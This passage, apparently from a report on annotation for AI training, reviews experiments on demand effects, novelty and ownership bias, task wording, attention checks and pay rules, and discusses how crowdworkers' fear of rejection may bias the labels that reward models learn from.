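If the effects follow a normal curve, about one in four is negative, meaning that telling participants the hypothesis shifts their responses away from it. About one in five is larger than half a standard deviation. A client who plans around the average of 0.21 could easily misjudge the size of the effect and has a fair chance of getting its direction wrong.

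Results vary more between studies than within them, so differences in the participants, the cue or the setting probably matter a good deal. Annotation differs from these experiments in all three.

### From participants to raters

None of the cues quoted above mentioned rejection. Participants who followed the "give more" cue in the dictator game lost money, and in most of the survey experiments a helpful answer earned nothing. By contrast, a rater who correctly guesses the client's taste may protect both current pay and future work. Among these experiments, Mummolo and Peterson's bonus comes closest to that incentive, but it was a single payment of 25 cents, and participants had nothing to lose.

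Pay can also weaken demand effects. De Quidt and colleagues found that the strong cues changed effort about three and a half times as much without a bonus as with one. The bonus gave people their own reason to press keys quickly, whatever the researchers wanted. A rater whose pay depends on matching a reviewer has no such separate reason, because the answer that earns the money is also the one the client seems to want.

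A researcher writing on the World Bank's blog noted that participants in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments played for trivial sums, never met the researchers and did not expect to deal with them again. People in aid programmes, the researcher wrote, may have received life-changing amounts of money and may think their answers will affect whether they get more. In one such programme, firms that had received support overstated to the government how many people they employed. A contract rater who depends on a client for next month's income has more in common with those firms than with the experiments' participants.

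The difference between levels and comparisons also matters here. A developer that discards every reply scoring below 4 out of 10 relies on the level of the score. If raters take a point off everything because they believe the client admires strictness, the developer will discard some good replies. An experimenter who asked the same raters to compare two chatbots probably wouldn't notice the change, since both would lose a point.

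Preference labels compare two replies, which removes a bias only if it affects both equally. A reward model uses only the gap between the replies' scores, so taking a point off both changes nothing. But the rater with the short story is reacting to warmth, and one reply is warmer than the other. In the terms used above, d₁ and d₀ differ, so the bias stays in the label. Suppose raters find the cool and warm replies equally good, and a wish to please the client adds half a point to the cool reply's score in the reward model. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the cool reply then rises from 50% to 62%.

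### The case for worrying less

There is a good argument that fears about raters are exaggerated. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the recent evidence and concludes that demand has limited potential impact and that good design normally deals with it. Participants who have just read what the researcher hopes to find mostly behave as they would have anyway, and many do so even when the researcher offers to pay them to comply. A phrase like "appropriately warm" seems unlikely to sway raters who ignore a plain request.

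The news task strengthens this argument because it closely resembles preference labelling. Respondents saw two items side by side, knew which one the researchers expected them to choose, and could comply with a click. MTurk workers did not follow the cue, though they were offered no bonus for doing so, and the Qualtrics respondents did not follow it even when offered one.

In de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, too, MTurk workers were not especially eager to please. They responded to the researchers' stated expectations about as much as the panel members, who had less experience of such studies. Researchers had suspected that MTurk workers would be more eager because their access to work depends on their approval rates. But if anxiety about approval made people generally compliant, the MTurk workers should have responded more than the panel members.

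That comparison is less reassuring about jobs in which approval depends on the answer. The MTurk workers had no particular reason to think that a small gift would lead to a rejection. When Mummolo and Peterson attached money to the answer, MTurk workers shifted their answers by 14 points in one experiment and perhaps 5 in another. The Qualtrics respondents did not shift theirs, but many of them seem not to have taken in the hypothesis. A rater who read that carelessly would struggle to keep the job.

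The experiments are good reason to doubt that one suggestive phrase in a set of guidelines will change many labels by itself. They are much weaker evidence about how a phrase that reviewers enforce affects raters who hope to keep the job.

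## Experiments in which people judge the asker's own product

Participants in the experiments above never judged something the researcher had made. Raters often do, since the replies they compare may come from the client's own chatbot. In the closest experiments, researchers offer people two identical or nearly identical products and tell them that one belongs to the person asking, or that one is new. Because the products work equally well, a consistent preference must come from what people believe about them.

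### The video players in Bangalore

In the summer of 2011, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, for *Yours is Better!* (2012). Of these, 200 were students at an elite graduate science institute and 250 drove auto rickshaws, which are three-wheeled taxis. Drivers in the city usually earned $5 to $10 a day.

Each interview took two or three minutes. The interviewer said she was a computer scientist trying to improve video players on phones. She explained that the same video would play on two phones, but that one "uses my new player". She then played a 21-second music video on the two identical phones, in random order, and asked for an honest opinion on which looked better or whether they looked the same.

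Two female graduate students conducted the interviews. One had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke the local language, Kannada. The other was a white foreigner who had been in Bangalore for about a month. She interviewed the students in English, and the local interviewer translated for her when she interviewed the drivers.

In the first experiment the two clips were identical, so "the same" was the correct answer, but only 56 of 200 men gave it. Another 103 preferred the interviewer's phone and 41 preferred the other phone, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Each row below covers 50 men.

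| Participants and interviewer | Interviewer's clip better | Other clip better | The same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 |

The ratio was 5 to 1 when drivers answered the foreign interviewer and around 2 to 1 in the other groups. Dell and colleagues left the "same" answers out of their tests, and without them chance could explain the difference between the two interviewers among drivers (p = 0.13). But most of the difference is in the "same" answers, which 22 drivers gave to the local interviewer and 8 gave to the foreign one. If all 50 drivers in each group are counted, 70% chose the foreign interviewer's phone and 38% chose the local interviewer's, a difference with a p-value of about 0.001 on a standard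 test.

If the 144 men with a preference had split evenly, 72 would have chosen the interviewer's phone, so the excess is 31 men out of 200, fewer than a ratio of 2.5 to 1 may suggest. The number who gave in could be higher, because some men who would otherwise have picked the other phone may have answered "the same" instead.

### A visibly worse clip

For the second experiment, the researchers lowered the quality of one clip by cutting its resolution from 640 by 480 pixels to 120 by 90, about a twenty-eighth as many pixels, and halving its frame rate. Some of the men compared the two clips without being told that either was connected to the interviewer. The researchers told the others that the worse clip was playing on her new player.

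| Participants and interviewer | Worse clip preferred | Better clip preferred | The same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, neither clip linked to the interviewer | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, worse clip linked to local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, worse clip linked to foreign interviewer | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, neither clip linked to the interviewer | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, worse clip linked to foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

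Linking the worse clip to the interviewer made it more popular in all three comparisons, and each increase was statistically significant. The difference between the foreign and local interviewers was also significant this time, but only barely (p = 0.049).

With the foreign interviewer, the share of drivers choosing the worse clip rose from 8% to 54%, which is a firm result. Dell and colleagues' summary, that people preferred the interviewer's product even when it was obviously inferior, is a little too strong. Among drivers who met the foreign interviewer, 27 chose the worse clip and 19 the better one, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). Still, a team that had sent only the foreign interviewer would have had no evidence that people prefer a sharp picture to a blurred one.

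Money is unlikely to explain the results. The students received only thanks. The researchers offered drivers a gift worth about $1 in the first experiment, but so many refused it that the researchers offered nothing in the second.

It is less clear why the foreign interviewer was so persuasive. She always had a translator with her when she interviewed the drivers, so her status, the translation and the presence of a second person could each have contributed. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women, which may also have mattered. People also don't defer to foreigners everywhere. Dell and colleagues mention research in rural Kenya suggesting that outsiders there may meet hostility and suspicion.

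### Letting people hear other opinions

*You Can Always Do Better!* (Vashistha, Okeke and colleagues, 2018), also co-authored by Dell, examined how social proof affects this bias. Social proof is the tendency to take other people's opinions as a guide. A driver who keeps quiet about a blurred picture out of politeness might feel that complaining is acceptable after hearing that other drivers complained about it.

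Other people's criticism is also a cue. A driver who hears it may conclude that the interviewer wants complaints and supply some, regardless of what he saw. Researchers could then mistake a drop in compliments for greater honesty. To tell the difference, they would need to show the same criticism to people judging a good product and see whether they also started finding faults.

Other people's opinions can move ratings. *Social Influence Bias*, a large randomised experiment on a social news website, found that an earlier positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct negative ratings, so these did not have the opposite effect. Showing raters both praise and criticism might therefore not leave them neutral.

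### When the only difference is the word "new"

The men in Bangalore learned from the phrase "my new player" that the player was both the interviewer's and new. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) tested the effect of calling a product new without claiming ownership of it. Their 48 participants used pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as colour or font, and in a tag reading "old" or "new". The researchers balanced the tags, positions and order of use across the versions, so a nicer colour could not favour the "new" version overall.

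Up to 77% of participants (about 37 of 48) preferred the version tagged "new". The tag also raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. Ratings of the chatbots depended more on which one the participant preferred. The favourite scored up to 11.6% higher than the other, although the two were identical. The same bias can affect both a rater's choice and their score, so a client who collects both should be careful about treating them as independent evidence.

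Performance changed less. Participants missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse, and their error rates were up to 7.2% lower with the "new" keyboard. Readiness to adopt new technology predicted how skilled people were, but did not prevent the "new" label from affecting their judgments.

### Pleasing the asker or expecting something better

A man who sees no difference between the phones but praises the interviewer's anyway is trying to please her. Another man may give the same answer sincerely, because he believes her when she says she is improving video players, looks for the improvement and sees it.

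It is reasonable to expect a new product to be better, and some of the advantage of new things does not come from a wish to please. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* points out that people avoid things that once disappointed them, so they never discover that the bad experience was a fluke. Someone who has one poor meal at a good restaurant may dislike the restaurant for years. Older products have had more time to be misjudged in this way. This cannot directly explain a choice between two unfamiliar phones, but it could give people a general habit of trusting new things.

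Dell and colleagues thought most of their participants were sincere. One student praised the frame rate of the interviewer's player and another said its colours were smoother, although the two clips were identical. But the interviewer asked every man to explain his choice, so anyone who had chosen her phone out of politeness also had to give a reason. Another participant said, "I've given you my honest opinion, so please don't be cross with me", which suggests that he was thinking about how she would react.

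The results are also ambiguous. Both interviewers called the player new, yet drivers favoured the foreign interviewer's more often. They may have been more eager to please her, or may have assumed that a foreign scientist writes better software. The responses to the blurred clip are harder to explain by expectation alone, because 38 of 50 drivers preferred the sharp one when neither belonged to the interviewer. However, Ma and colleagues did not say who had made anything and still produced a preference about as strong as the overall Bangalore preference. Some of their participants may have guessed that the researchers had built the "new" version, so that result does not completely rule out a wish to please.

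Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2024), in *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, led people to believe they were testing a research-based keyboard. These people typed better and rated the experience more highly. People can't fake typing well, but they can try harder with a keyboard they think matters to the researcher. The better typing could therefore have come from that extra effort or from really expecting more of the keyboard.

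An experiment could separate the effect of expecting a better picture from the effect of wanting to please the interviewer by varying whether she learns the answer. Every participant would hear that one phone has the interviewer's new player. Half would tell her which phone they preferred, and half would vote by secret ballot. Both groups would have the same reasons to expect a better picture, but only those who answered aloud could please her. Suppose that 50% choose the phone with her player when they are told nothing about it, 60% choose it on the secret ballot and 72% choose it aloud. Expectation would then account for 10 percentage points and pleasing for 12.

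This works only if participants trust the ballot. The ballot can identify people who say what they don't believe, but it can't distinguish people who came to see an improvement because the interviewer plainly hoped for one from people who would have seen it anyway. Corneille and Lush attribute this kind of change in experience to demand characteristics.

A second comparison could separate the effect of newness from that of ownership by having the interviewer present her own old player alongside someone else's new one. People would favor the new player if they trust new things, and the old one if they want to please her. Neither Dell and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues included that combination.

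### From the roadside to remote rating

A rater working from home has no interviewer present, which should weaken the wish to please. In *Quantifying the Effect of Social Presence on Online Social Conformity*, Wijenayake, van Berkel and colleagues (2021) found that people online conformed least when signs of other people's presence, such as public answers, were missing. Telling online participants the hypothesis has also had mostly small effects, which fits this expectation. Still, Iarygina and colleagues concluded that demand characteristics remain a serious problem even in fully automated experiments.

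The type of judgment may matter as much as the setting. People who give away more of a dollar to please a researcher lose money, but people who praise one of two identical clips lose almost nothing, so even a very weak wish to please can decide their answer. The 2.5 to 1 ratio is therefore poor evidence that the men cared much about pleasing the interviewer. Raters are in a similar position when they find two chatbot replies equally good, but not when they clearly prefer one.

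Remote raters also have to worry about their work being rejected, which the drivers in Bangalore did not. No money depended on the drivers' answers, so any pressure on them had to come from goodwill or deference. Contract raters probably feel less deference toward a distant company, but they could lose pay. The Bangalore figures could therefore be too high or too low for annotation, and there is no obvious way to adjust them.

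The wish to please could even bias ratings in the opposite direction. The interviewer presumably hoped that people would like her player, but a client that hires raters to find faults in its own chatbot seems to want criticism, so raters who wish to please it may mark the chatbot down.

Raters can favour the client's product only if they know or can guess which reply came from it, so hiding the source removes much of the problem. If they did know, and favoured it at the ratio found in Bangalore, the client's new chatbot would win about 72% of the comparisons in which raters had a preference, even if it were no better than the old one.

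A reward model would be affected less directly, because it usually scores the text of a reply without knowing who produced it. If the client's replies had a recognisable habit, such as opening with a short summary, the reward model could learn to favour that habit. A ratio of 103 to 41 corresponds to a reward score lead of ln(103/41), or about 0.92 points. The chatbot would then learn to open with summaries, even if raters were only being nice about the client's product.

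## Experiments on task wording, attention checks and pay rules

The interviewers in Bangalore told people which video player was theirs. Requesters rarely tell annotators anything like this, but workers can still infer what the requester wants from the question wording, the examples in the instructions, the checks on their work and the pay rules.

### Reading a question as part of a conversation

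A dinner guest who asks "Is there any salt?" wants somebody to pass it. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such exchanges in 1975 by arguing that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be informative, relevant and clear. When the literal words don't meet that standard, listeners use the context to work out what the speaker probably means. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied this idea to questionnaires. People filling in a form usually can't ask the researcher what a question means, so they treat everything on the page, even the numbers on the rating scale, as a deliberate hint.

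In *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016) asked MTurk workers whether they favoured the "Data Sharing Act", a law that does not exist. Some workers had just answered a question about Google giving users complete control over the data they share with advertisers. Others had answered one about the government letting its agencies collect data from people's emails and browsing histories. Support for the act was 46.5% after the Google question and 9.1% after the government question.

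These workers had to decide what the act was before they could form an opinion of it, and the previous question was their best clue, so they were not necessarily trying to please anyone.

A rating scale can also suggest what answer is normal. Hauser and colleagues asked another group how many hours of television they watched a day. When the highest option was "more than 4.5 hours", 3.4% of people chose it. When the scale instead ran from "up to 4.5 hours" to "more than 8.5 hours", 19.6% reported watching more than 4.5 hours. People tend to assume that the middle of a scale is the average, and few want to report something that looks extreme. Hauser and colleagues also cite an experiment by Norenzayan and Schwarz that is even closer to a demand effect, in which people adjusted their explanations to suit the researcher's interests, which they could infer from the survey's letterhead.

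Small details of a task do not always affect people's answers. In earlier research, people answered differently about rare activities, such as attending poetry readings, when the scale started at 0 instead of 1. Hauser and colleagues made the same change and found no difference.

The rater in the short story's opening case reasoned much as Grice would predict. A cooperative reader will assume that the client included so many warnings about flattery because avoiding it matters most, and will mark down the warmer reply. But readers who look for a reason behind every feature of a document will sometimes infer reasons its author never had. The client may have added those warnings after one bad week, without thinking about earned praise.

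### Copying the requester's examples

Examples are an especially strong hint, because they show workers what the requester has already accepted. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 benchmarks, which are sets of test items for language models. Crowdworkers had written the items after reading instructions with a few examples. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common phrase in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' items.

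On average, 72.7% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one pattern, and so did 60.5% of the items that workers wrote. For one benchmark, workers had to write questions about how long events last. All three examples in the instructions contained "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although they could have written "For how much time" or "What is the duration of". In 5 of the 14 benchmarks, the pattern was more common in the workers' items than in the examples.

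The match does not prove that workers were copying, because "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration and the requester and the workers might have chosen it independently. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to write questions with and without seeing examples. The students used "how long" in 68% of their questions when they had seen examples and 38% when they had not. For a second benchmark, the pattern "What is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. Only 10 people took part, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the differences are large. The 38% figure also suggests that much of the "how long" pattern would have appeared without examples.

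The crowdworkers may have copied the examples because they thought the requester wanted similar questions and might reject unusual ones. They may also have been saving effort or have run out of ideas. Parmar and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations. Their participants were also writing questions, while raters judge existing text. Guidelines in which every example of a good reply happens to be cool in tone could influence raters similarly, but this study did not test that.

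Crowdworkers wrote those benchmarks between about 2017 and 2020. Today a requester may ask workers to review a label proposed by a language model, which is a much more direct hint than an example. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators from Prolific, who tagged excerpts from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some annotators saw only the excerpt. Others also saw a model's choices, either in a list labeled "Suggested tags:", in the same list with a note that it came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

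Annotators adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. The suggestions did not save time. Annotators without them spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt, while those with them spent between 66 and 91 seconds, partly because they had an extra question to answer. When the researchers graded a language model against the assisted labels, which it had in effect helped to produce, its score went up.

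Schroeder and colleagues explain the result by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. Requester-pleasing could also have contributed. The plain heading "Suggested tags:" named no source, so a worker might have assumed that the requester had chosen the tags and would check for them. Annotators found the tags about equally helpful when the heading named AI as the source, which fits anchoring somewhat better, although a worker can find a suggestion unhelpful and still be afraid to ignore it.

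Annotators may also accept a suggestion to save effort. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found that people were less likely to correct a label presented as AI-generated if they had to supply the right value when reporting an error. To isolate requester-pleasing, an experimenter could show all annotators the same tags, but tell half that the requester chose them and half that a previous worker did. Anchoring and laziness should affect both groups about equally, so any extra agreement among those told the requester chose the tags would come from deference to the requester.

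### What a trick question teaches

A common attention check looks like an ordinary survey question. Wadley (2015), in *Online survey researchers should be cautious with trick questions*, describes one headed "sports participation", which asks people which activities they do regularly and lists several sports. Instructions above the list tell them to ignore the question, choose "other" and type "I read the instructions", and anyone who selects a sport such as tennis fails the check.

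David Hauser and Schwarz suspected in 2015 that the trick question did more than measure attention. They gave people the question and a short test of reflective thinking, in random order. In one item from such tests, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people must work out how long 100 machines would need to make 100. Many answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five. Participants scored higher on the test when the trick question came first. In a second experiment, answering the trick question first also improved answers to problems about probability. Participants seem to have learned from it that an obvious answer might be wrong.

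That lesson is useful only when the obvious answer is wrong. *It's a Trap!* (Sunderrajan, 2014) mentions a study in which Hauser and Schwarz used the "Moses illusion", a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, when the ark was Noah's. People who had already seen a trick question made fewer mistakes on this item but more on a straightforward question whose obvious answer, Switzerland, was correct. The study is unpublished, so its result deserves caution, though the pattern makes sense. With the short story, a suspicious rater who at first prefers the warmer reply might decide that its warmth must be the trap.

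Later work limits this worry. Hauser and colleagues ran 12 small experiments on question design, including the ones about the Data Sharing Act and television, with nearly 1,200 MTurk workers. Half of the workers saw the trick question at the beginning and half at the end. The researchers thought a trick question might make people study the other questions more closely and so respond more to subtle hints. Or it might convince people that the researcher was not a cooperative speaker, and so they would stop looking for hints.

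In 11 of the 12 experiments, neither expected effect appeared. The exception was a question about how important television was in people's lives, where the range of the earlier scale affected answers only among people who had not yet seen the trick question. That result was borderline (p = 0.075), and a dozen tests should produce about one like it by chance. The two effects could also have cancelled each other out, but it would be odd for that to happen nearly every time.

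Hauser and colleagues suggest that trick questions affect only later tasks that look tricky and have a right answer, although they have not tested this explanation. If they are right, trick questions should have little effect on a rater who is simply asked which of two replies they prefer. But a rater who knows that the task contains gold questions may see even a question about taste as part of a test.

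About 93% of these workers passed the trick question. They had probably seen many before, which may be why one more made so little difference. In *Attentive Turkers* (2015), Hauser and Schwarz found that MTurk workers read instructions more attentively than college students, even when the check was of a new kind, and responded more strongly to a tiny change in a text. Attentive workers are probably also quicker to notice unintended hints from the requester.

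### Guessing which work gets paid

Workers also form beliefs about what a requester will pay for, even when the instructions don't mention it. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) offered 1,000 MTurk workers 50 cents to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some workers were explicitly guaranteed the 50 cents if they found at least one mistake, and there was one in the opening lines. They found an average of 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers who were told nothing about what would be accepted (p = 0.015).

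Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that workers normally believe poor work may go unpaid, and work harder because of it. On Grice's account, a requester who says "at least one mistake" also seems to imply that one is enough, so the guarantee may have lowered the standard workers aimed for as well as removing their fear of not being paid. Either way, workers were adjusting their work to what they guessed the requester would accept.

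A vague standard can lead workers to do more than they need to. In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues promised some workers a $1 bonus for finding at least 5 mistakes in an article, and others the same bonus for finding at least 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so the percentage target could never require more than 5. But the workers did not know the total, and those with the percentage target found 1.9 more mistakes on average (p < 0.001).

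Ho and colleagues describe this behaviour with a simple model. A worker chooses a level of quality, x, to maximise

p · P(paid | x) + b · P(bonus | x) − c(x).

Here p is the basic pay, b is the bonus and c(x) is what the worker gives up, mainly effort, to produce work of quality x. The two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The model explains why workers also found 1.3 more mistakes when the researchers promised everyone an extra dollar regardless of performance (p-value 0.036). They had more to lose if the requester rejected their work. This matches the earlier model of a rater who expects review, in which higher pay slightly increases the pressure.

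Proofreaders can improve their chances of being paid by reading more carefully, but extra care does not help with every task. When Ho and colleagues asked people to transcribe handwriting or heavily accented speech, bonuses had little or no effect, and workers who spent longer did no better. Choosing between two replies of similar quality may be another such task, since another five minutes of reading will not always show which is better. A rater worried about being paid can still improve their chances by thinking about which reply the client would choose. If x stands for an opinion instead of a level of care, the same formula predicts that raters will move toward the opinion they think is most likely to get them paid.

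Under some pay rules, workers don't have to guess what the requester wants. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) give a hypothetical example in which workers judge whether products are relevant to a search for "paella pan" and earn a bonus for each relevant product they find. The bonus gives them an obvious reason to apply a loose standard of relevance.

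### Gold questions about taste

Workers usually cannot tell gold questions from ordinary ones, so they have to treat every item as a possible test. In the photo-screening example described earlier, workers had to match the requester on at least 4 of 5 gold questions. Suppose a client uses the same rule for questions about tone, with its own preferences as the key. If each match is independent, a rater's chance of passing depends on how often they give the client's answer:

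| Share of answers that match the client's | Chance of matching at least 4 of 5 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 34% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 92% |

A careful rater whose taste agrees with the client's 70% of the time will fail almost half of these checks. If the same rater learns to predict the client's taste well instead of using their own, they might match 90% of the time and nearly always pass.

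The check would also change who stays on the project. Suppose 50 raters answer honestly and match the client's answers 70% of the time, while another 50 predict the client's taste and match 90% of the time. If the client drops anyone who fails, about 14 of the honest raters and 42 of the predictors would remain after two batches. Three quarters of the remaining raters would then be predicting the client's answers, even if nobody had changed their behaviour, and the ratings would mostly reflect the client's taste rather than the raters' own preferences.

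### When agreement earns the bonus

Under agreement-based pay, raters have to predict each other's answers. Suppose four in five raters, answering honestly, would call a reply acceptable. The client pays a 10-cent bonus to any rater whose answer matches that of another rater chosen at random. One rater finds the reply unacceptable but expects 70% of the others to accept it.

A rater who finds the reply unacceptable has a 0.7 chance of a bonus for answering "acceptable", worth 7 cents on average, and a 0.3 chance for answering "unacceptable", worth 3 cents. The rater will therefore answer "acceptable" unless giving an honest answer is worth more than 4 cents to them. Raters who find the reply acceptable have no such conflict, because their honest answer also has the higher average bonus.

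If all the dissenters reason this way, every rater answers "acceptable" and the 20% who object to the reply disappear from the data. The rate at which two randomly chosen raters agree rises from 68% (0.8² + 0.2²) when everyone is honest to 100%. A client who measures quality by agreement will conclude that the labels have improved and will have no way to find out about the hidden objections.

The pressure to conform grows as more dissenters give in. If half of them conform, 90% of the answers are "acceptable". A remaining dissenter who notices this can expect 1 cent for answering honestly and 9 cents for conforming, so honesty now costs 8 cents instead of 4. Stubborn raters slow this process, as do raters who assume that everyone shares their taste. A dissenter has a financial reason to conform only if they know, or at least suspect, that they are in the minority. One who expects only 40%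 of the others to accept the reply will expect to earn more by answering honestly.

Other pay rules can avoid this. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so dissenters need not lose pay by being honest.

There is some evidence that thinking about other workers changes how people answer. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, tested social and financial incentives on workers doing a content-analysis task, in which people read material and answer questions about it. Most of the schemes had weak effects. Workers were more accurate when the researchers asked them to think about how their peers would respond and attached money to the result. According to Ho and colleagues, 4 of the 14 schemes tied pay to performance. Of those 4, only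 a penalty for disagreeing with other workers gave clearly different results from ordinary pay.

The bonus at stake was only about 3 cents, on top of a basic payment of 30 cents. The scheme may have worked by making people read more carefully, or by encouraging them to drop unusual answers that happened to be wrong. Either way, it improved accuracy, which the researchers could measure only because they had a standard to mark the answers against. The experiment does not show how the same penalty would affect honest differences of opinion.

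### Where checks improve the answers

A requester could reasonably defend checks and bonuses on the grounds that they work. Kung et al. (2018) note that questions telling people which answer to select have been very successful at screening out careless respondents. Ho and colleagues asked workers whether pairs of pictures were identical. Workers who could earn a bonus for getting 80% right did better than every other group, including workers who received the same total pay unconditionally.

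In tasks like these, trying to match the requester is usually harmless. An annotator who wants to guess the answer key should look for the difference between the pictures, which is what the requester wants, so their best guess at the key is also their best judgment. The two can differ when the question is whether a reply is warm enough. Beck makes a related distinction between objective labelling, where the goal is to find the true label, and subjective labelling, where disagreement between annotators is considered information worth keeping. A check that removes disagreement damages subjective labelling, even though it helps with objective labelling.

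Agreement-based pay can also do harm when a right answer exists but most raters get it wrong. If 70% of raters share a mistaken belief about aspirin, a nurse who knows better will usually lose the bonus. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* points out that hiring more workers cannot correct a bias they all share. Gold questions avoid this problem as long as the requester's key is correct.

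Many annotation jobs mix questions of fact and judgment, since a reply can get a date wrong and also be too warm. A requester can limit the harm from test questions by testing people only on the parts that are hardly in dispute. Schroeder and colleagues did something similar in their tagging study, first giving some excerpts to a separate group of annotators. For the New York discussions, they kept as test questions only those on which 13 or 14 out of 15 people had agreed. About 12% of answers to the test questions were still wrong, which suggests that even easy checks catch some mistakes.

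Disagreement on a matter of taste can also come from carelessness, and agreement-based pay hides both careless answers and real differences of opinion. Suppose that half of the missing 20% in the example had misread the reply, and the other half had understood it and disliked it. The 4-cent bonus would make both halves answer "acceptable". A factual question about what the reply said would catch many of those who had misread it, and would give the others no reason to hide their opinion.

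## What crowdworkers say about rejection and guessing

Crowdworkers have described their worries in surveys, interviews and online forums, and many of these worries are about rejection. The experiments on pay rules show workers adjusting their answers, but not what the workers were worried about.

### What a rejection costs

A requester who rejected work on MTurk could keep it without paying, and the rejection lowered the worker's approval rate. Turkopticon, a site where workers review requesters, warns in its guidelines for academic requesters (2014) that each rejection leaves a mark on a worker's "permanent record" and may take them below the cutoff for other tasks.

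Many requesters set the approval-rate cutoff high. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 requesters, most of whom had used MTurk. One considered an approval rate above 95% good, another required 98%, and a third required 99%.

With a 99% approval-rate cutoff, it takes 99 approvals to make up for one rejection. Suppose a worker has 990 approvals from 1,000 submissions, and a requester then rejects a batch of 20. The worker's rate drops from 99% to 97.1% (990 / 1,020), and the worker then needs 1,980 approvals in a row to get back to 99%.

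Some requesters also require a minimum number of approved tasks. Kummerfeld reviewed forum posts, blogs, courses and Amazon's own advice for *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), and concluded that a minimum of 5,000 or more was common. Workers in a few Reddit threads said they had taken between a month and a year to reach 5,000, with a median of 2.25 months. Kummerfeld estimates that 5,000 tasks take almost 200 hours, at 140 seconds each. At that speed, the worker with 20 rejections would need about 77 hours to recover.

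Only 19% of tasks required a minimum number of approvals, so newcomers could still find work. But the tasks with that requirement paid a median of $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 across the platform.

Requesters have some reason to use approval rates. Kummerfeld gave two labelling tasks to groups of about 15 workers with different records, and the groups with rates below 99% consistently did poor work. On the harder task, finding every mention of two people or things in a document, fewer than a quarter of the workers in those groups reached an acceptable score. A requester who reads this result will probably keep the cutoff at 99%, which makes a rejection more harmful to careful workers too.

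### How often requesters reject work

Rejection can be very rare. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined 712,930 submissions that 408 Prolific workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. Researchers approved about 99.7% of the submissions that they either approved or rejected. In 60 cases, a worker had used ChatGPT despite instructions forbidding AI, and the researchers still approved every submission.

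However, these workers had made about 1,750 submissions each on average, so a 0.3% rejection rate is roughly five rejections per worker. A regular worker may therefore remember several rejections even though any one task is very unlikely to be rejected. In addition, Prolific mainly hosts research studies, and requesters who buy labels may be stricter.

An average also hides mass rejections, in which a requester rejects a lot of work at once. Kauffman relied on MTurk as a full-time job before becoming an organiser with Turkopticon, and *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) lists mass rejections among the problems that workers regularly brought to the group. In a petition, Turkopticon accepted that bad workers deserve rejections but asked for a limit on how many could count against an approval rate. If only one rejection per batch counted, the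 worker in the example above would need 99 approvals to recover instead of 1,980.

Workers are also right to suspect that some requesters reject answers for being unusual. Rothschild and colleagues interviewed requesters, some of whom treated the most common label as correct and rejected submissions that disagreed with it. Others checked submissions against labels they had written themselves. One accepted nearly everything unless a worker seemed to be ruining the data on purpose. Workers usually can't tell in advance which kind of requester they are dealing with.

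### Avoiding risky tasks

McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, analysed 1,092 comments that 391 US workers wrote about MTurk's participation agreement. Of these, 437 dealt with rejection. The workers agreed that careless or dishonest work deserved it. They objected to rejections caused by broken tasks and to requesters who gave no reason or never answered their messages. One worker asked how people who had genuinely tried could know what to correct next time.

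Rejection was a less spontaneous concern than the total of 437 comments suggests. The researchers had divided the agreement into eight topics, and 303 of the comments on rejection came from two topics that were explicitly about rejected work. In the other six, about 18% of comments mentioned it, which is still a substantial share but less than half of the overall 40%.

Many workers protected themselves by avoiding unfamiliar requesters and favoring short, concrete tasks with clear standards. One worker wanted clear standards so that people could "complete a task the way the Requester wants them to". *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on using crowdworkers to fight misinformation, found that some workers also avoided studies with several sessions because they thought rejection was more likely.

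This kind of avoidance could affect labels even if no worker changes an answer. If a requester asks which replies are "appropriately warm" and gives no further guidance, the most cautious workers may skip the task. Those who stay may worry less about rejection or be more confident that they can guess what the requester likes. The requester would not know who had looked at the task and left.

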